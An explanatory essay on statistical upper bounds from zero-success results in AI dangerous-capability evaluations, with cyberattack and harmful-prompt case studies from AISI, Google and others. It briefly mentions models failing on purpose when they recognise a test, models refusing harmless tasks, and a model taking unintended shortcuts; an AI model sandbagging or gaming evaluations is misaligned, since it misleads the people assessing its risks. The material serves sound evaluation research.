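Only a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every sample size, although Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from that same model. The Bayesian version puts a prior on the correlation ρ as well as on the success rate. With their priors, the 20-by-10 record gives an upper bound between 8% and 9%. The record contains almost no information about ρ, so this bound largely reflects the prior on ρ, which has a mean of about 0.6.

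### Borrowing a correlation, or reporting both extremes

One alternative is to estimate ρ from other data. *German health interview and examination survey for adults (DEGS)* describes a national health survey whose planners took ρ from an earlier survey, where it ranged from 0.005 to 0.036. An AI evaluator could likewise estimate ρ from easier tasks of the same kind, or from a stronger model that solves some of the tasks. A small pilot can be enough. Zhou and colleagues used two or three runs on half of their problems to predict the correlation on the other half, with an average error of about 0.1.

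Published correlations for AI are much higher than those for health surveys. Zhou and colleagues found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95, and on average their models either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most of their models 64 times on each question and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of tool use and multi-step reasoning.

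These ranges are wide enough to change the conclusion. On GAIA's 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o succeeded 6.6% of the time with a correlation of 0.30, and GPT-5 succeeded 44.2% of the time with a correlation of 0.63. In the 20-by-10 example, the beta-binomial bound would be 3.5% with GPT-4o's correlation and 6.4% with GPT-5's, so only the first would be below a 5% threshold.

In that case, borrowing from the stronger model would have been cautious, and so would using GPT-4o's correlations on the easier GAIA questions, 0.56 to 0.66. But in Zhou and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest correlation and Qwen-Turbo, a weaker model, had the highest, so borrowing from the stronger model would not have been cautious there. An evaluator who borrows ρ should therefore use a value near the top of the plausible range and explain where it came from.

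The other option is to report the bounds at both extremes, which requires no estimate of ρ. For the 20-by-10 test, the bound is 1.5% if attempts at the same task are independent and 13.9% if they always agree. The results therefore support a 15% threshold but not a 1% threshold, whatever the value of ρ. For a 5% threshold, the conclusion depends on ρ, so the evaluator has to argue for a value.

Even the higher bound assumes that the 20 tasks are independent. If they are variants of five software flaws, and the model solves either all or none of the variants of each flaw, the evaluator has five trials and a bound of 45.1%. The tasks also need to represent the population. Milletarì and Kundu note that extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix.

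### More tasks or more attempts?

If new tasks cost nothing, the evaluator should use as many as possible and attempt each one once. Mustahsan and colleagues write the variance of the average score, for *n* tasks and *T* attempts at each, as

σ_b²/*n* + σ_w²/(*nT*)

With a fixed number of attempts, *nT* doesn't change, so the second term stays the same while the first shrinks as the evaluator adds tasks. The zero-success bound behaves in the same way. These are the bounds for 200 failed attempts, using the beta-binomial model for ρ = 0.5:

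| Tasks | Attempts at each | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 2 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 40 | 5 | 1.5% | 3.2% | 7.2% |
| 20 | 10 | 1.5% | 5.0% | 13.9% |
| 10 | 20 | 1.5% | 8.2% | 25.9% |

With one attempt at each of 200 tasks, the correlation doesn't matter, and the evaluator doesn't have to defend a value for it.

Adding attempts to a small suite lowers the bound much less than adding tasks. Under a beta distribution, the chance that a task produces no successes falls only as a power of the number of attempts, as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) also shows. At ρ = 0.5, raising the attempts from 10 to 100 for each of 20 tasks lowers the bound from 5.0% to 2.9%. Using the same 2,000 attempts on 200 tasks, with ten attempts per task, would lower it to 0.5%.

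In practice, a good hacking task can take an expert days to build, while another attempt costs only computing time. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of attempts per task that gives the most precise average for a given budget:

√[(1 − ρ)/ρ × (cost of a task / cost of an attempt)]

If adding a task costs as much as 100 attempts and ρ is 0.5, this gives ten attempts per task. The formula is for the precision of an average score, but it also works reasonably well for zero-success bounds. With a budget equal to the cost of 2,200 attempts, an evaluator could afford 21 tasks with one attempt each, 20 tasks with ten, or 11 tasks with 100. If every attempt failed, the beta-binomial bounds would be 13.3%, 5.0% and 5.2%. The third plan's bound is almost as low as the second's, but it depends far more on the assumed correlation. If attempts at the same task always had the same outcome, the third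 plan's bound would rise to 23.8% and the second's to 13.9%.

Repeating tasks is clearly better than adding new ones when the claim concerns one named task, when no other suitable tasks exist, or when attackers could retry many times. Estimating ρ also requires a few repeats.

A model's temperature setting controls how random its answers are. At a temperature of zero, repeated attempts come out nearly identical and add almost no information. A higher temperature makes the attempts differ more, but it also changes the model's behaviour, so the bound would apply to the model at that temperature. Evaluators should therefore be careful about changing the temperature to make repeated attempts more informative. Miller advises against adjusting it merely to reduce statistical noise.

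### Prompts, responses and campaigns

A report can also count successes in one unit and trials in another. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. The company tested 328 harmful prompts and reported four cases in which the model's response was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. It sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all.

The rate of four in 328 is per prompt, with a one-sided upper bound of 2.8%. Users receive individual responses, and the card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Dividing four by 1,640 would mix prompts with responses. If Anthropic counted a prompt whenever at least one of its responses was harmful, between four and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.2% to 1.2% of the total. The card reports that one of the four prompts succeeded in about half of its samples, which suggests that harmful responses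 cluster on particular prompts.

The choice of unit would also have mattered if no outputs had been harmful. The bound would have been 0.9% with the 328 prompts as trials, but 0.2% with the 1,640 responses counted as independent trials. Kaur recommends that reports state the unit, the number of responses per prompt and the intraclass correlation, along with a bound that accounts for the clustering.

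Human testers are a more extreme case. An expert trying to get dangerous help from a model might send 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last. Kaur counts this whole campaign as one trial, which tests whether this expert, with this much time, can get the model to help. The messages are not independent, because an unpromising reply changes what the expert tries next. They also don't have the same chance of success, because a late message may build on everything the expert has learned.

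A second trial requires starting again with a different expert, or at least with no information from the first campaign. If five such campaigns of 100 messages each all fail, the upper bound on the success rate per campaign is 45.1%. Treating the 500 messages as independent trials would give a bound of 0.6% on the success rate per message, which is not the rate at which determined attackers succeed.

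## When does a failed attempt say nothing about the model's ability?

Suppose the file that should hold the flag is missing from the laboratory's test server. Every attempt will fail, whoever makes it. The upper bound is 13.9% after 20 failures and 0.15% after 2,000, but the laboratory has learned nothing about the model in either case. More trials reduce the error from chance, but they don't help if the test records failures for some reason other than a lack of ability.

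### A scorer that misses successes

The easiest fault to correct for is a scoring program that overlooks some real successes. Let *s* be the probability that the program records a success when one has occurred. An attempt then produces a recorded success with probability *sp*, and the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *sp*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the usual formula, but as a bound on *sp* instead of *p*. To get the bound on the true success rate, the evaluator divides by *s*:

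*p* = [1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)] / *s*

If the program catches 80% of successes, the laboratory's 20 failures give a bound of 17.4%. (False alarms can be ignored here, because they would only make a record of zero successes less likely.)

The number of failures needed for a threshold *p*₀ becomes

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *sp*₀)

For a 5% threshold and *s* = 0.8, this is −2.996 divided by −0.0408, or 73.4, so the laboratory needs 74 failures instead of 59. If it stopped at 59, a model with a success rate of exactly 5% would pass 9.0% of the time. With *s* = 0.5, the laboratory needs 119 failures. With *s* = 0, as on the server with no flag, no number of failures is enough.

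### Positive controls

A clinic that tests blood for a virus also tests samples known to contain it, to check that the test can detect the virus. An AI evaluator can run the same kind of positive control by giving the test to a person or model known to have the skill. The share of their real successes that the program records estimates *s*.

That estimate has its own uncertainty. If an expert breaks into 20 servers and the program records 16 of the break-ins, the best estimate of *s* is 0.8, but the true value could be much lower. A cautious evaluator divides by a lower limit for *s*. Since either limit could be wrong, the evaluator can allow a 2.5% error for each, which keeps the total risk at or below 5%. For a 5% threshold, the numbers are:

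| Successes recorded in the control | Estimate of *s* | Lower limit of *s* | Failures the model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 56.3% | 130 |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 70.8% | 103 |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83.2% | 87 |
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 96.4% | 75 |

Even if the expert control succeeds in all 20 attempts, the required number of model failures rises from 59 to 87. If the evaluator cannot independently confirm the expert's successes, they can use the expert's plain pass rate as *s*. Any real failures by the expert make that rate too low, so the resulting bound is conservative.

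Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, ran a positive and a negative control before an experiment on how AI models use information from earlier in a task. Each episode required a fact that the model had seen several steps before. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, answered correctly in all 160 episodes when the program repeated the fact as the model needed it, and in none of 160 when the program withheld it. The first result puts *s* at 98.1% or more with 95% confidence, and the second shows that the model could not pass without the fact.

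### Broken tasks

Scoring faults often belong to particular tasks, so repeating a task repeats the fault. If six of the laboratory's 20 tasks are impossible to pass, ten attempts at each produce 60 meaningless failures. Dropping those six leaves 14 tasks. If attempts at the same task always have the same result, the bound on the success rate for tasks like these 14 rises from 13.9% to 19.3%. The bound on the average success rate over the original 20 tasks can't fall below 30%, however many attempts are made, without an assumption about the six broken tasks, because the model might be able to do all six.

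Such faults are common in well-known coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects and uses hidden tests to check whether a model's repair works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. In one case, the tests required a function name that the problem statement did not give, so a correct repair that used another name would fail.

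The 59.4% applies only to OpenAI's sample, which was drawn from problems that a model often failed. The faulty problems it found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. But evaluators of dangerous capabilities also tend to want hard tasks, and choosing tasks that earlier models failed will likewise produce a suite with a higher share of broken ones. If 59.4% of the laboratory's 20 tasks were impossible, about eight usable tasks would be left, and the bound would be 31.2%.

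OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check put the share at 27.4%, and a separate panel of engineers put it at 34.1%. Some of the faults make tasks easier to pass instead, because weak tests accept incomplete repairs. Models had reached an 80.3% pass rate by then, so if 30% of tasks are broken, at least a third of those were still possible to pass, and treating every broken task as impossible would overcorrect.

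Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model does through the command line, had similar problems. The release note for version 2.1 (2026) lists repairs to 28 of its 89 tasks. Nine had stopped working properly because something they relied on from the internet had changed. Eight gave the model too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. Another task's instructions specified one database language, but its tests were written for a different one. After the repairs, every task in the set had been solved at least once.

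*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports that the repairs raised scores by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents but hardly changed their ranking. A faulty suite can therefore still be good enough to compare models, since the faults affect all of them. The same faults can make an upper bound wrong, because the bound depends on the score itself.

The SWE-bench faults also show how a positive control can mislead. The hidden tests came from the same code change as the official repair, so that repair passes by design, even when the tests reject every other correct solution. A control needs solutions by people who have not seen the official one. A strong model can also be a poor control. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, so an evaluator who used it as a control would have concluded that those tests worked. In at least one case,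 the model's reasoning showed that it remembered details from the software's release notes.

Sometimes a task works as designed, but the model fails before it reaches the skill being tested. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British institute AISI tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated network focused on operational technology (the systems that run industrial equipment). The model did not complete it, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so AISI concluded that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems.

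### Refusals and crashes

A refusal does not show that a model is unable to do a task. If the laboratory's model refused ten of its 20 attempts and failed the other ten, the laboratory has ten trials of its ability and a bound of 25.9%. If the model refused all 20, the laboratory has no trials. Even the 25.9% bound depends on the assumption that the model would have done no better on the attempts it refused, which is doubtful if it refuses the most dangerous requests and knows most about those.

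Models can also refuse unexpectedly. In Lencevicius's experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused a step in 1% to 2% of multi-step episodes. Nearly all of these episodes were set in a fictional store of biological samples. The scoring rules counted them as failures, although the task was harmless. Refusals are also among the main remaining errors in Terminal-Bench 4.0.

Counting refusals as failures makes sense in a control argument, where the claim is about the model with its safeguards in place. For an inability argument, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends testing a version of the model in which safeguards do not suppress capabilities.

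Infrastructure errors usually do less damage. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on memory and processing power. Under the strictest, 5.8% of attempts ended in an infrastructure error, often because the system shut them down for briefly using too much memory. If such errors were unrelated to how well an attempt was going, *s* would be 0.942 and the laboratory's bound would rise only from 13.9% to 14.8%. Most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway, and tripling the allowance cut errors to 2.1% without clearly changing the score.

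Beyond that point, however, Anthropic found that the success rate rose by almost four points while errors fell by only 1.6 points. The extra memory made new approaches possible, such as installing large software packages. Replacing crashed attempts with new ones under the same memory limit would not reveal those successes.

### Budgets that run out

Evaluators also limit the length of each attempt, usually by capping the number of tokens (word fragments) the model may read and write. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, none of the tested models could complete the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a limit of 10 million could have run 59 attempts or 59,000 and seen no successes. The resulting bound on the success rate would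 apply only to attempts of up to 10 million tokens.

The effect also appears in shorter tasks. AISI found that about 8% of the tasks in its suite of narrower hacking problems were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. It estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task the most capable models could complete 80% of the time from roughly two hours of human expert work to roughly 14.

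Even 100 million tokens may be too few. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was still completing more steps of The Last Ones as it approached that limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues later compared five models on the same test in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) and found that three were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest model had levelled off, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further. A newer version of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but only after completing a high share of the steps.

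More tokens do not always help. McFadyen and colleagues gained only 0.3 percentage points on SWE-bench Pro by nearly doubling a budget of about 16 million tokens. An evaluator can look for such a plateau by plotting the success rate against the budget, but after zero successes the plot is a flat line at zero whether or not the model was close to finishing. Counting partial progress, such as steps completed, gives some warning, because a model that gets further with each increase in budget may start to succeed just beyond the limit.

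A model's score also depends on how many answers it may submit. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly on five benchmarks, scores rose on all five, by 6 to 17 points. On one set of expert questions, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it was not. Someone breaking into a real server can usually see whether an attempt worked, so a test that accepts one answer and gives no feedback is harder than the real attack.

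Larger token budgets can be affordable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, on joint work with Irregular, reports that attempts limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. At that average, 59 trials would cost about $590.

### How much can better elicitation add?

A model also needs suitable tools and instructions. A harness is the software that supplies them and decides what the model sees at each step. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo originally exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. With a harness from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

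In terms of the scoring correction, the first harness captured about 7% of the model's single-attempt success rate with the second. If a laboratory recorded 59 failures with a harness that poor, the correction would raise its upper bound from just under 5% to about 70%. The correction has little practical use here, though, because an evaluator learns the ratio only after finding the better harness.

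In Lencevicius's experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 failed all 200 episodes when the harness dropped older parts of the conversation to save space and the model had no way to look up the missing fact. The usual formula gives an upper bound of 1.5% on its success rate. With the full conversation, the same model succeeded in all 200 episodes. The positive control had not revealed the problem because it repeated the fact just before the model needed it. A control has to run under the same conditions as the real trials, or it will miss the faults those conditions cause.

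Lencevicius designed these episodes to isolate the effect of lost information, so real tasks should seldom show such a complete reversal. Gaps between harnesses on other tests are still large:

- *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple harness, while the best public harness reached 62.2%.
- On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, Lencevicius measured a gap of 63 points between two official harnesses, using one model on four games with a single run of each.
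- *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) compares two sets of harnesses for Claude Opus 5 on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. One averaged about 40 points on 20 of the games, and the other scored 100 on every game.

The best harness depends on the model. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), GLM 5.3 scored 0.435 with one harness and 0.094 with another, while MiniMax M3 scored 0.072 with the first and 0.366 with the second. Each model attempted only five tasks, and a software defect spoiled two of GLM's runs, so the exact scores are unreliable. But an evaluator who tested MiniMax only with the first harness would have badly underestimated its ability.

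Few of these scores started near zero, and people are more likely to publish a harness that helped than one that did not. The scores show that a large gap is possible, but not how often a model that always fails would succeed with better elicitation.

Barnett and Thiergart note that a model might also recognise that it is being tested and fail on purpose. Further failures would then be no evidence about its ability.

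### Matching the test to a threat

A bound that holds only for one harness and one budget can still be useful if a particular attacker would face the same limits. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets the standard at the amount of improvement a motivated bad actor would carry out. It concedes that the stopping point is unclear, because there is always another way to improve a model's performance. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* similarly relates elicitation to the resources of different attackers, including technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power.

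Evaluators may have advantages over such attackers. Barnett and Thiergart mention access to versions without safety training and the ability to train a model specifically for the dangerous task. If those versions also fail, that is fairly strong evidence that an amateur attacker would fail too. It is weaker evidence about a state with its own experts, and evaluators lose these advantages if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it.

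*Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if an attacker would need to succeed at that task to cause the harm. If there is another route, even a correct bound on the model's success rate at the task may be irrelevant to the risk. The paper says the assumption that the task is necessary may be justifiable for human misuse, but it sees no clear way to justify it for an AI system acting on its own, which might find routes that no human would think of.

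Readers can judge whether the test matches the attacker only if the evaluator describes both together. AISI asks evaluators to report every limit on tokens, turns, cost and time. The report should also identify the harness and the exact version of the model, and state whether its safeguards were active. It should give the results of the positive control next to the bound, along with the number of refusals and crashes and the rule for counting them. The laboratory could then claim, for example, that an amateur using the stated harness, this version of the model with its refusals removed, and at most 50 million tokens per attempt would break into servers of this kind less than 5% of the time.

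Such a claim can go out of date even if the test had no mistakes. As tokens become cheaper, the same amateur can afford longer attempts. The model may also change while keeping the same name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, the network that the earlier version had failed to complete.

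## What have small test suites for frontier models actually shown?

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had not completed Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial network, in any attempt. In May, it reported that a later saved version of the model had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Either the model had improved, or the first version could already complete it and happened to fail every time.

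### Chance or a better model?

AISI's April post does not give the number of attempts at Cooling Tower. On The Last Ones, its other simulated network, Mythos Preview made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, so ten is a reasonable guess for Cooling Tower too. Other models made between five and 15 attempts at The Last Ones. The April result would have meant the following for each of these counts:

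| Attempts in April, all failed | One-sided 95% bound | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval | Chance of a split this uneven if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 52.2% | 26.4% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30.8% | 10.5% |
| 15 | 18.1% | 21.8% | 5.2% |

The last column comes from Fisher's exact test, which compares two success rates in small samples. Suppose each checkpoint had ten attempts and both had the same success rate. Three of the 20 attempts succeeded, and the test calculates the probability that all three would fall among the ten May attempts by chance. The first success falls there with probability 10/20, the second then with 9/19 and the third with 8/18, and the product is 10.5%.

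The Cooling Tower results alone don't establish that the model improved. If its success rate had been 15% in both months, it would have failed all ten attempts in April about 20% of the time, and succeeded three or more times in May about 18% of the time. Taken separately, the April result rules out rates of 25.9% and above, and the May result rules out rates below 8.7%, so any rate in between is compatible with both.

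The Last Ones adds some evidence of a real change. The April checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the May checkpoint in 6 of 10. If the checkpoints were equally able, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur 18.5% of the time, so this comparison is also weak. Combining the results from both networks gives stronger evidence. The May checkpoint had nine of the 12 successes, and if the checkpoints were equally able, it would have had nine or more about 3.4% of the time, given the number of successes on each network.

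That calculation assumes that the model made ten attempts at Cooling Tower in April, that the attempts were independent, and that the tools and token budget were the same in both months. The comparison was also chosen after the results were known, so 3.4% is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, AISI attributes the stronger results to the newer checkpoint, which is an unsurprising explanation. The model most likely did improve, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

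The April bound applied only to the April checkpoint, so it was not wrong. AISI concludes that large jumps in capability can occur without a new model release. A developer that keeps training after clearing a checkpoint has to decide how much the model can change before it needs a new test.

AISI itself claimed no success rate in April, and it did not treat the failure as proof of weakness at attacking industrial systems.

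### Zero completions of The Last Ones

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones from start to finish, so every earlier model that AISI tested on it has a zero-success result. In this test, as McFadyen and colleagues describe it, a model has to steal data from a protected internal database, and evaluators group the 32 steps into nine milestones. These are the bounds for the earlier models:

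| Model | Attempts and token limit | Upper bound on completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 at 100 million | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 at 100 million | 25.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 each at 100 million | 45.1% each |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o | 10 each at 10 million | 25.9% each, for the lower limit only |

Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 attempts, and the runner-up, Opus 4.6, completed none of 10. These are the same counts as in the Cooling Tower comparison, so chance would again produce a split this uneven 10.5% of the time. From completions alone, AISI could not be confident that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6.

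One way to get more out of the data is to pool the earlier models. The six tested at 100 million tokens failed all 40 attempts between them. If all seven models had the same completion rate, the three successes would all have come from Mythos Preview only about 0.6% of the time. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview was better than the earlier models as a group, but it doesn't show that it was better than any particular one.

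The second is to count completed steps, which can give warning that a result of zero completions may not last. On average, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Step counts alone do not bound the completion rate, because the last few steps may be much harder than the rest.

Even a tight bound on The Last Ones would apply only to that network. AISI has two such networks, and if a model failed every attempt at both, the bound on its average success rate across networks of this kind would be as high as 77.6%, however many attempts it made. Both are also easier targets than many real ones, because they have no active defenders and setting off alarms carries no penalty. Success on them is therefore limited evidence that a model could attack well-defended systems, but failure is somewhat more reassuring, provided that the model had enough tokens and suitable tools.

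### Gemini 3 Pro and thirteen unsolved attacks

The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes a zero-success result that Google used in a release decision. Google tested the model on two sets of hacking challenges. The older set has 12 hard challenges, each testing one skill, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of them, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. That score put it above Google's alert threshold, a warning level below the critical one. The newer set has 13 challenges that simulate complete multi-stage attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them end to end.

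Google counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt captures the flag. It made 75 attempts per challenge with Gemini 3 Pro, according to the report's appendix, which gives no separate figure for the newer set. Across all models and difficulty levels, it made between 10 and 200. If the 13 new challenges had 75 attempts each, the model failed 975 times in all. The bounds for 75 attempts, and for 10 as a pessimistic alternative, are:

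| What the bound covers | 75 attempts each | 10 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on any one of the 13 challenges | 3.9% | 25.9% |
| Average success rate over these 13 | 0.31% | 2.3% |
| Average over similar challenges, if attempts at the same one always agree | 20.6% | 20.6% |

The last row assumes the 13 challenges were drawn at random from a larger population, but Google designed them to cover seven patterns of attack. With 75 attempts per challenge and a moderate correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same challenge, the beta-binomial model gives an upper bound of 4.7% on the success rate.

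Google says it raised the number of attempts for newer models to get a better signal on difficult tasks that models rarely complete. In the top row, going from 10 attempts to 75 cuts the bound for each challenge from 25.9% to 3.9%. A low success rate would still be easy to miss, because a model that succeeds on a challenge 1% of the time fails 75 attempts in a row about 47% of the time.

Google claimed that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level for cyberattacks, which it defines as enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. This definition doesn't include a success rate, and Google didn't claim any of these percentages. It relied on cybersecurity experts' review of the results to conclude from "0 of 13" that the model was below the critical level. Outside testers also found that hard tasks remained more difficult for the model, and Google kept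 safeguards against cyber misuse in place as a precaution.

Google's basis for its judgment seems reasonable, but the zero successes support that judgment less than Google's wording suggests. Google writes that "preliminary results" on the new challenges "confirm" that the model is below the critical level. The 13 failures are good evidence that the model could not often carry out those attacks on its own. But an attacker might only need help with one or two expensive stages, and the model had solved 11 of 12 hard challenges testing individual skills. More attempts at complete attacks would not settle whether such help adds up to severe harm, because that depends on Google's estimates of what each stage of an attack costs.

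On two of the 11 solved challenges, the model had found an unintended shortcut. The experts judged that it could probably have solved both properly, and Google counted them as successes. This was the cautious choice, because doubtful cases should count against a claim that a capability is missing.

### A maximum that cannot go any higher

The same report shows how a small sample can hide rare successes even when the score is not zero. To test whether Gemini 3 Pro could automate AI research, Google used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that take a person several hours. It imagined a user with 32 hours of running time per task, spent on 16 attempts of two hours each, who keeps the best result. Google made 24 attempts at each task. It then repeatedly drew 16 of those 24 at random, noted the best score in each draw, and computed a 95% confidence interval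 from the spread of those best scores. (One task hides its scores from the model, so Google averaged them instead.)

This method, called bootstrapping, can only reuse scores that occurred, so the top of the interval can never be higher than the best of the 24 attempts. Yet 24 attempts without a better result only show, with 95% confidence, that a better result occurs in fewer than 11.7% of attempts. If the rate were 11.7%, a user who made 16 attempts would have about an 86% chance of getting one.

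The interval can therefore leave out a result that most users with this budget would get. This is unlikely, since 24 attempts would miss such a result only 5% of the time. Google also reports that the overall score was substantially below its alert threshold, and the size of that gap is probably better evidence that the model was below the threshold than the width of the interval. But an evaluator whose model is close to a threshold should not treat the top of a bootstrap interval for the maximum as an upper bound. The same problem is more obvious after zero successes, when every resampled result is also zero.

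### Claims without a count

Other developers' claims are harder to put into this form. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) cites third-party testing for the claim that the model's ability to carry out complete cyberattacks remained below that of a human professional. This is a comparison with a person, and xAI attaches no success rate to it. To test it statistically, an evaluator would need results from professionals on the same tasks, and their success rate would have its own margin of error. If five professionals attempted a task and two succeeded, for instance, their true rate could be anywhere from 7.6% upward at 95% confidence. A model with no successes would then need a bound below 7.6%, or 38 failures at that confidence level, before the evaluator could say that it was worse. (To hold the combined risk of error at 5%, both limits would have to be stricter.)

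Sometimes we know how much a test cost but not how many attempts it included. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) discusses an Anthropic experiment in which a model tried to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser. The model produced two crude exploits for about $4,000 in computing charges, or about $2,000 each. According to the paper, the setting was artificial, and this figure is not the price of an exploit that would work in practice.

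Two successes in $4,000 of spending give only a rough estimate of the average cost per exploit. If successes come at a steady average rate per dollar, the true average could be as high as 6.3 per $4,000 at 95% confidence, which is about $640 per exploit. An attacker cares more about the cost per exploit than about the success rate per attempt, and it can be estimated from total spending and the number of successes, without counting attempts. The rule of three works the same way when there are no successes. If an evaluator spends $3,000 and sees no exploit, the average cost of one is at least about $1,000 at 95% confidence. These figures assume that the evaluator spends the money as effectively as an attacker would.

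### The longest tasks are the fewest

The tasks that matter most for severe harm tend to be long, and long tasks are expensive to build and check. METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, has a suite of 228 tasks, but only five of them take a person 16 hours or more. If a model failed all five, the upper bound on its average success rate for tasks that long would be 45.1%. Results on the other 223 tasks can lower this bound only if the evaluator assumes some relation between success on shorter tasks and success on longer ones.

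AISI's suite of narrower hacking problems has a similar gap, with only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI names this as one reason its estimates for long tasks are uncertain. Failing all six would give an upper bound of 39.3% on the success rate. In fact, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the newer Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

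Passing all six tasks is limited evidence, just as failing all six would be. At 95% confidence, it shows only that the average success rate on tasks like these is above 60.7%. AISI says its tasks are not long enough to show where the models' reliability would start to fall. A suite this small could not have shown that a model lacked the ability, and now that a model has passed all six tasks, it cannot show how far the ability extends.

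Success rates have also risen quickly from zero. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. A year later, AISI measured a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview on those tasks. The earlier zeros may have been accurate when AISI recorded them, but they did not hold for long.

### Larger suites that measure something else

Some suites have hundreds or thousands of items, but most of them test whether a model will produce harmful output when asked, not whether it can. A highly capable model that refuses every request would get a perfect score, and so would a model too weak to give a useful answer.

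Kaur, from the research group at the security company APIsec, examined eight such suites, ranging from 250 to 2,100 items. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, has 520 prompts. If none of them produces harmful output, the upper bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The same result on the largest suite gives a bound of 0.14%. These bounds are much lower than those from the hacking tests above because writing another prompt takes much less work than building another network.

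In the audit, Kaur assumes rates of harmful output from 0.3% to 8%, drawn from published estimates rather than measured, and calculates what a suite of each size could detect. Seven of the eight suites are large enough to keep the risk of false clearance below 5% if the true rate is 1%, but none are if it is 0.1%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful output on AdvBench 59% of the time.

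A test suite can be large enough to support a safety claim about a model but too small to show that the model is safer than its predecessor. 299 prompts are enough to show that a model's rate of harmful output is below 1%, provided none of them produces any. But Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in that rate from 1% to 0.5%. The eight suites would have between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting it.

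The eight suites measure different things, as Kaur acknowledges. The 250 items from XSTest are safe prompts that check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench, the largest suite, is a multiple-choice test. A bound on harmful output computed from either would make little sense.

The prompts also don't resemble ordinary use. Kaur compared two of the suites with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This difference doesn't matter much for a claim about attackers, whose requests may look nothing like ordinary ones, but nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare with. The 0.57% bound therefore applies to prompts like those in AdvBench, and how far it extends to real misuse is unknown.

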